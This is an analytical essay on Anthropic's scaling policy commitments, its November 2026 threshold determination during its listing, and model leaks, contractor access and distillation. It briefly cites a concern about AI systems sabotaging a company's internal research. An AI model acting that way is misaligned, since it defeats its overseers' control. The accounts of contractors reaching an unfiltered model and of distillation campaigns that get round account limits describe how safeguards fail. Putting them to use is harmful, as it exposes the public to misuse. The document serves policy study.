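If Anthropic is clearly ahead, its promise to delay lasts only until competitors catch up, and the delay gives them time to do so. A company with a four-month lead could have to wait at most about four months, even if its safety problem needs two years of work. The promise commits Anthropic to using any lead it has for safety, which is more than most frameworks require, but it does not keep a dangerous model off the market until the danger is under control.

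Anthropic has to keep up with its relevant competitors only if all of them are well protected. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have highly capable models, and one rival protects its model very well while the other barely tries. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. It only has to try to copy the careful rival's better safeguards where this isn't too burdensome. One careless developer is therefore enough to stop the stronger commitment from applying, and Anthropic may have no influence over that developer.

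The promise to copy better safeguards does not depend on how capable anyone's models are, so it can apply now. Williams and Freund consider it a valuable addition and hope other companies will adopt it. Unlike the old pause commitment, it never requires Anthropic to stop anything.

All three promises also depend on evidence that is hard to get. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, or even of their models, especially models still in training or used only internally. He rejects the opposite rule, that Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence of what its rivals were doing, because that rule could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thinks is good for the world. He expects the appendix to do little good or harm and sees it mostly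 as a signal of intentions.

Anthropic must raise its own requirements only if it confirms that its rivals are being careful, so a lack of evidence always counts in favor of continuing. OpenAI's adjustment clause puts the burden of proof the other way, since the company has to confirm that a rival is being reckless before it lowers its requirements.

More openness could reduce the problem. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic had strong assurance against catastrophic misalignment, it would publish the evidence or offer it privately to its competitors. He says such commitments could prevent a race to the bottom if others made them too. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If every leading developer had them, claims about safeguards would be much easier to check. For now, the conditions for delay depend on information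 that competitors have little reason to share.

### A capable rival with weak safeguards

The table does not include the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Suppose that a competitor releases a highly capable model with hardly any safeguards, while Anthropic has a comparable model that it cannot yet make safe. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case, because it is not clearly ahead, its competitors are not all well protected, and this competitor has no better safeguard to copy.

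The commitments that apply regardless of what rivals do still stand. Anthropic could not cite the release as grounds for removing its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons, whereas the 2024 clause might have let it lower them. The new policy is therefore firmer than the old one about safeguards already in place, but looser about the stronger safeguards that future models may need. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with high requirements and could reduce them if its competitors did not match them. It now starts with lower ones and raises them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

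To go ahead with its own risky model, Anthropic would follow a special procedure for arguments based on marginal risk. The procedure starts when Anthropic determines that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies its decision partly on marginal risk. Its Risk Report must then cover four additional subjects:

1. What it knows about how its present and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors.
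2. How these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk.
3. What benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy.
4. What it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic does not define "major role" or say who decides whether marginal risk plays one. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls on interpreting the policy, would presumably decide. If the officer found that the role was not major, the officer and the chief executive would have the final say.

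This procedure is stricter than OpenAI's clause in some ways and looser in others. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards without a board vote and does not have to account for its lobbying. But it must find that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise overall risk and must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has set no such conditions, so it can proceed with a model whose risks it considers high if it discloses its reasoning and obtains the approvals.

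Anthropic also does not specify whether the approval must come before a model's release. It publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but it attaches the four disclosures and the approval to the Risk Report. The public could therefore learn the reasoning some months after the decision, and in redacted form.

The procedure also depends on Anthropic's own finding that the risk is high. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of the August report's discussion of both absolute and marginal risk. But Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, so it had little need to rely on its competitors' conduct. The policy's plan for high risk is still largely untested.

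### Whether the promise was worth keeping

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic kept its promise while that was easy and dropped it when it might soon become hard. Karnofsky reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky, who would lead the rewrite, had also been pushing for the change since February 2025, so he was already arguing against part of the policy when Anthropic described it as a public commitment that May. He insists that the change was meant to fix design flaws and was not prompted by high present risk or a sudden loss of hope for regulation. Even so, the flaw he wanted to fix was that the promise might soon require something the company did not want to do.

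Williams and Freund defend the decision by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the emergency clause when the time came, but then it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer that it drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They think an honest account of a company's limits is better than a commitment it will not follow.

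The incentive they describe remains under version 3.4, because Anthropic can avoid the extra disclosures and the vote by finding that risk across the industry is not high. The incentive should be weaker than before, since an unwelcome finding now leads to an uncomfortable report rather than a halt to the company's work. This is an advantage if it leads to more honest assessments. But dropping the halt also removes the main deterrent, because a candid report does not by itself stop a dangerous release.

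Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke the clause. Some people expected that moment to cause productive alarm. He thought hardly anyone would react, and that other developers would learn to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He believed that revising the policy earlier, on principle, would send a better message.

Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first and became more positive as they studied it, but they still see real losses. Under the old promise, a pause would have been a believable sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps drawn in regulators. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justifies the release. They also worry that other companies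 will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own frameworks without adding similar reports and public goals.

They think Anthropic could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment depends on what competitors do, so the collective-action argument does not explain why Anthropic made neither. They add that if regulation is the real solution, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. Amodei partly meets this objection in his November essay, where he proposes legislation with outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

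Self-reporting is another weak point, because Anthropic sets its goals, grades its progress and chooses most of the redactions. Outside review has begun on a small scale. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report, then published a second review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. The trust has been able to request such a review since April, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report. In his earlier *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he found nothing in the policy's list of thresholds and safeguards likely to constrain the company in an important way. He put more weight on the reports and the Roadmap, and on the power of executives, the board and the trust to veto major advances.

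Anthropic can still pause if it chooses to. The appendix to the original version 3.0 did not mention this. In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover, and called the addition a clarification. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. These statements leave the decision entirely to the company, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its own unilateral commitments.

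The company has since accepted a delay, though a much shorter one than the years Karnofsky feared the old policy might demand. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was not satisfactory. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

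## A threshold is reached as Anthropic prepares to go public

Twenty days before it announced that delay, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its initial public offering that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on that threshold. A stock market listing changes what a company must disclose and who loses money when it holds a model back, but Anthropic's policy has no procedure for one.

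### From the first filing to the delay

Anthropic filed for the listing on October 26, 2026. Among other risks, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterward. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this warning with the versions in two later amendments.

In the first amendment, on November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past. It added that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more of the new text. Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and on what it expected from its next models. It also wrote that it did not intend to let its Claude models design and develop frontier models entirely by themselves without meaningful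 human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering revising its policy to keep humans in control of development.

Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a system card dated November 9. It concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in the second amendment, it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed the sentence about current models. Zinner points out that both documents can be correct, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

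Anthropic continued to prepare the listing and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this. The second case, which Anthropic relied on in November, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It has three conditions:

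1. Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. It compares the rate with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
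3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

At twice the normal rate, a company makes two years' worth of progress in one. Because AI progress multiplies from year to year, doubling the rate squares the yearly increase. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which gives a 9-fold increase in effective scale. At double the rate, the yearly increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9). An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

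The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excludes cases where AI makes research much faster but other factors offset the gain, because progress might then continue at a steady rate. The November determination therefore used a fairly demanding definition.

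### How close the measurements were

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of that report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold yearly increase instead of an 81-fold one. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

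METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. AP (2026) reported the doubling as the main finding, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

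Nobody can tell from a range that wide whether a company has passed a threshold of exactly two, so Anthropic had to make a judgment. Making it early is reasonable because benchmark results trail the research that produced them. A company that waits for proof of faster progress will act after the acceleration has happened.

However, outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

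The determination is also evidence about incentives. Karnofsky had described heavy pressure under the old policy to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds. With the threat of a halt gone, Anthropic relied on forecasts to declare a threshold met before any released model had met it. This fits the argument that milder consequences lead to more honest assessments. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to declare it. IT之家 notes that skeptics see a prospectus as partly a sales document, and a company about to automate AI research may look like a better investment.

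### What the determination requires

Several duties in version 3.4 depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. That definition works well for the threshold's first case, since a model either can or cannot replace the staff, but poorly for the second, because acceleration belongs to a whole line of research rather than to one model. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that had met it. Whether an expected model counts depends on the wording of each duty.

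| Duty | Condition | Did the determination bring it into force? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | A highly capable model exists or is imminent, and no competitor will clearly soon have one | Only if Anthropic also has clear evidence of its lead |
| Match the protections of careful competitors, with a delay if necessary | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, are strongly protected | Not without strong evidence about those competitors |
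| Get an outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk | No, because the required coverage does not extend to models that are only expected |
| Publish a separate risk analysis within 30 days | Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed publicly | No, because this requires a finding about an existing model |

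An expected model clearly counts only for the first duty, and only if it is imminent. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that it was ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, so it probably had no such evidence.

Anthropic does list safeguards alongside the threshold. It plans ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers and regular assessments of whether its models behave as intended. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The fourth safeguard is better internal testing for jailbreaks, work that Anthropic had largely done by October. But according to a footnote, the list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, so Anthropic would be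 committed to these measures even if it had never made the determination.

The stronger measures are only recommendations for the whole industry. They include preventing misuse by company insiders, and Anthropic suggests that controls should limit even the chief executive's ability to bypass the rules on internal use.

The policy does require Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The next report is due by February 2027, six months after the August one. In the second amendment, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the determination.

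Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to notify the public promptly when it meets a threshold. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of the determination from the filing, because a company that sells shares has to warn investors about serious risks.

In August, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic did neither in the weeks after the determination, and did not need to, because meeting the threshold this way required so little of it.

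### The steps Amodei announced

Amodei had published the first of his two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He proposed three steps: embedding evaluators at AI companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and having the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In the second essay, Amodei still rejected a full stop, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he was convinced that developers needed to slow down during what he called the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

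In passages quoted by CyberScoop, he wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He said METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now had evaluators inside the company. He also said Anthropic would try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to help train later ones.

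*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause in general releases. Accounts of its length differ, as CyberScoop applies the six weeks to the release and TechCrunch applies them to the start of training for the next model. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei sets no date for new releases and ties them to better classifiers.

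No clause in version 3.4 appears to have required any of this. The policy requires Anthropic to keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as before, but Amodei referred to a higher standard that "we believe more capable models require", which the policy does not specify. The closest text is the sentence from April in which Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That leaves the decision to management. Amodei presented the delays as the result of the company's general approach, and his stated reason for pausing releases was the state of the classifiers, not the threshold.

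The steps also go further than Anthropic's recent statements suggested. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the company supported a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would host evaluators but would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic held back releases without waiting for anyone else. This was more restraint than its framework demanded, though it is consistent with the June position because the company continued its research.

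The steps differ in how much they do about automated research. Better misuse classifiers protect against customers with bad intentions but do little to slow a company that uses its own models to build the next ones. The two-week wait and the limits on internal use address that problem directly. The wait gives testers time to find a serious flaw before a model influences its successors, but it will catch only flaws that show up quickly. Because the wait is a trial, Anthropic can also end it.

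Management chose these measures, so it can reverse them. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalize its first steps over time. Until it does, outsiders have no published test for whether the classifiers are good enough, and no way to tell whether the company resumed releases because it met its standard or because it no longer wanted to wait.

### Who can hold back a model in a listed company

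Anthropic told investors that it might delay its products. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes the release process in the prospectus. Before each release, an internal team examines abilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case and may postpone the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this process. An investor who buys shares after reading the prospectus has little basis for complaining that a delay was unforeseeable.

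The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases, but others also hold formal powers. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they could install directors willing to accept a costly delay. The seven founders will together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

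Ordinary shareholders have little power over any of this. Sharma notes that shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms in court must hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This protects management equally from investors who want a faster release and those who want a slower one. Amodei is the chief executive, a director and a founder, so much depends on his judgment. Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust, and who makes sure that required approvals come before a release.

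Investors can still put financial pressure on Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace, so Anthropic is counting on rapid growth. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

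Anthropic can still afford a short delay. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand, and it can keep selling its existing models while new ones wait. A long delay, or a series of them, would be harder to sustain, because customers could move to competitors while Anthropic kept paying for computing power. Waiting also sets a company back further as progress accelerates. At double the rate, a six-week pause would lose as much progress as the company used to make in twelve weeks.

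Sharma recommends that companies work out in advance what a 90-day delay would do to their cash, contracts and pay. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot justify the decision only afterwards. Anthropic could adopt both measures whatever its competitors do, but neither is in version 3.4.

The business plan creates a subtler pressure. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic has made recursive self-improvement the core of its strategy and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors are paying for the same activity that the company's most important threshold is supposed to keep in check.

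### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Critics mainly targeted this conflict in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which they published on November 18, ahead of the listing. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, explains that the research organization joined to challenge the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

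The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, sets out the case in more detail in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It points out that, according to the prospectus, Claude writes more than 90% of its own code, and that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses executives of warning about extinction in public while presenting self-improvement to investors as a "competitive advantage". Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop the work immediately and push for laws that would make competitors stop too.

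Some of the criticism overreaches. The institute cites METR for the claim that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improvement nearly doubled its speed, but leaves out how uncertain that estimate is. The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", though the company publicly announced and defended the February rewrite. "Quietly" better describes how it disclosed that it had met the threshold. The central charge is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic describes a danger, measures its own progress toward it and continues under a policy that does not require it to stop.

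In an essay published twelve days after the statement, Amodei argues that many developers can build powerful AI, so the risk depends largely on how they do it, and that a careful company can get others to copy its practices. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and cites the November delays as examples. The delays support his claim that the company will make some sacrifices for safety, but they do not meet Aguirre's demand, because Anthropic slowed parts of its work and did not give up automated research.

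Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, but version 3.4, from July, was still the current policy. The revision it had mentioned to investors, meant to keep humans in control of development, was therefore not yet in force. Anthropic had also not written the two-week wait or the higher standard for misuse classifiers into the policy.

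## Models are leaked, stolen or copied

Anthropic could hold back its models in November because it still controlled them. Delays, misuse filters and account bans have no effect on a copy that someone else holds. A company can lose control of a model in several ways, and each defeats different safeguards.

| Event | What it defeats | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes the weights | Filters, monitoring and access controls, all at once | Almost nothing about the copy |
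| Outsiders reach a restricted model | Limits on who may use it, and any filter missing from that route | Cut off access and check the records |
| A rival trains its own model on the answers (distillation) | Regional limits and account bans | Block further requests, but not recall answers already sent |
| Plans or code become public | Secrecy about unreleased models and how the company protects them | Change whatever the leak exposed |

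The best-known leak of model weights happened before any company had a safety framework. In March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing the weights of its Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted them online. Meta could not recall the copies. Llama was far too weak to help cause a catastrophe, so the case is evidence that a leak is permanent but doesn't indicate how much harm one would do today.

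### Which attackers the frameworks cover

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND gave companies a common scale for protection against theft. The scale has five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
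| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when a target is a top priority | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

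Anthropic describes its security by type of attacker instead of by level. It said in its February 2026 Risk Report that its ASL-3 protections should prevent weight theft by most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and by unsophisticated insiders. It excluded from this claim state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. This seems to put ASL-3 above SL2 on RAND's scale but below SL3, which includes protection against insiders.

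That is probably enough for the lowest threshold in Anthropic's policy. For models that help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends roughly SL4, which includes protection against states. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its automated research threshold, but as Mowshowitz notes, its August Risk Report still described ASL-3 security, which does not claim to protect against states. Anthropic broke no promise, because its policy only recommends the higher level, and it has since delayed training to improve security.

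OpenAI requires "High" security controls for any model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the security controls for that level. It had not specified them in the April 2025 text, and the question became practical with Astra. In its table of these requirements, OpenAI does not say which attackers each standard should stop, so a reader cannot tell from the table whether High security is meant to stop a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

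A fixed level of security also protects less as AI improves. RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, but a small group with a model that can do a specialist's work can attack like a larger one. Security that stops criminals today may not stop them once they have such a model. OpenAI mentions its own infrastructure as a possible target of a model at the Critical level.

### Why Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders

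Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. On May 14, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It adopted the standard with Claude Opus 4 that same month.

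Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not call for protection against these people. It said the risk from known biological weapons comes from large numbers of users getting an unfiltered model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works across many requests, was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly changed the risk. For automated AI research, it mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

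The argument about biological weapons works if a thief keeps the weights private. It is much weaker if the thief publishes them, because one theft then gives any number of people an unfiltered model. Anthropic cannot patch published copies the way it can patch a jailbreak. The small number of possible thieves makes a theft less likely, but it does not limit the damage if one happens.

That number may also be larger than it sounds. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as anyone, whatever their skill, who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. At a company that trains and serves models every day, this could include much of the technical staff.

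The February report also gave a different reason for the exclusion. Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", whereas in 2025 it had argued that such protection was unnecessary. Both can be true, but the admission makes the earlier argument look more convenient, because if Anthropic had concluded in 2025 that insiders did matter, it might have had to delay Opus 4 or miss its own standard.

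Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and it monitors for malicious staff as well as outside attackers. In July 2026 it also stopped giving fully unredacted Risk Reports to all regular staff, partly because the company was growing and some information needed tighter limits. Anthropic does not promise that these measures would stop a determined insider with access to the weights.

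### How outsiders reached Mythos

In March 2026, documents about an unreleased Anthropic model called Mythos became public. Curry (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* that the documents described it as the company's most capable model yet and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks. A leak like this shows attackers that there is a model worth reaching and shows competitors what they have to match, though it does not let anyone use the model.

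The next month, outsiders gained access to the model itself. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group had been using Mythos Preview since its limited release, and that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also relied on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and a source said the members had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond a vendor's systems.

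In its August Risk Report, Anthropic described what may be the same incident, although the details do not match exactly. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had obtained a credential for Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

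Anthropic could end the access so quickly because the model had stayed on servers it controlled. Its detection was weaker, since it learned of the problem from an outside tip. These contractors do not appear to have had access to systems that process weights, so they were among the people Anthropic's safeguards were supposed to stop, rather than the sophisticated insiders it had excluded.

The incident happened on the same kind of contractor platform as the long lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had left its vendors to vet these workers, and many vendors could not reliably screen out even people seeking known chemical or biological weapons. A framework that mainly covers the company's own staff and servers can leave out this risk. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

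Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that anyone used the access to develop biological weapons. He worries more that someone used it to train another model.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" only when someone systematically collects a model's answers without permission and gets around controls, such as regional limits, to do it. The attacker never accesses the weights, so even SL5 security would not prevent the attack.

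According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in February 2026 of doing this through 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* adds that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a developer's own releases can quickly strengthen the rivals whose progress it has to plan for.

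On September 8, the US government made a broader accusation. In a joint advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies traced the campaigns back to late 2024 and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

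According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said DeepSeek had run organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and that its famous $5.6 million training cost excluded the cost of the data it obtained this way. They said Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government directed them.

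None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li in the state newspaper Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry had taken a similar line after an earlier accusation against Moonshot, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's note to its translation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

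The evidence has improved since that earlier dispute. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw little evidence for the claim against Moonshot, and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations. The September advisory was much more specific, but it came from one side of a trade and technology conflict. A Reuters investigation in November used Chinese sources. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese competitors (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). This is good evidence that the practice is common in China, though it does not confirm every charge against the six companies.

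It is less clear how much distillation adds to catastrophic risk. Anthropic argues that the copies may lack the original's safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House warned in April that distillation can remove guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", a concern that has little to do with mass casualties.

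Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, can copy only what those answers contain. If a filter blocks instructions for making a pathogen, the new model cannot learn them from those answers. It can still gain general skill in reasoning and programming, which also helps with hacking, from answers to ordinary requests that no misuse filter would stop. The new model's developer decides what safeguards to add, so a model built partly by distillation can still have some. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

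Anthropic's framework barely covers distillation. Anthropic removed it from the ASL-2 security standard in October 2024 because the models under that standard were not yet dangerous enough, but said it remained a concern for more capable models. Version 3.4 mentions distillation only in its record of past changes. Its recommendations cover harm through the company's own products and through stolen weights, but not through distilled models.

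Preventing distillation also has drawbacks. The agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know. Mowshowitz notes that a developer that fears copying has to hide more of its models' reasoning, including from users who would like to check it.

### What happens after a theft

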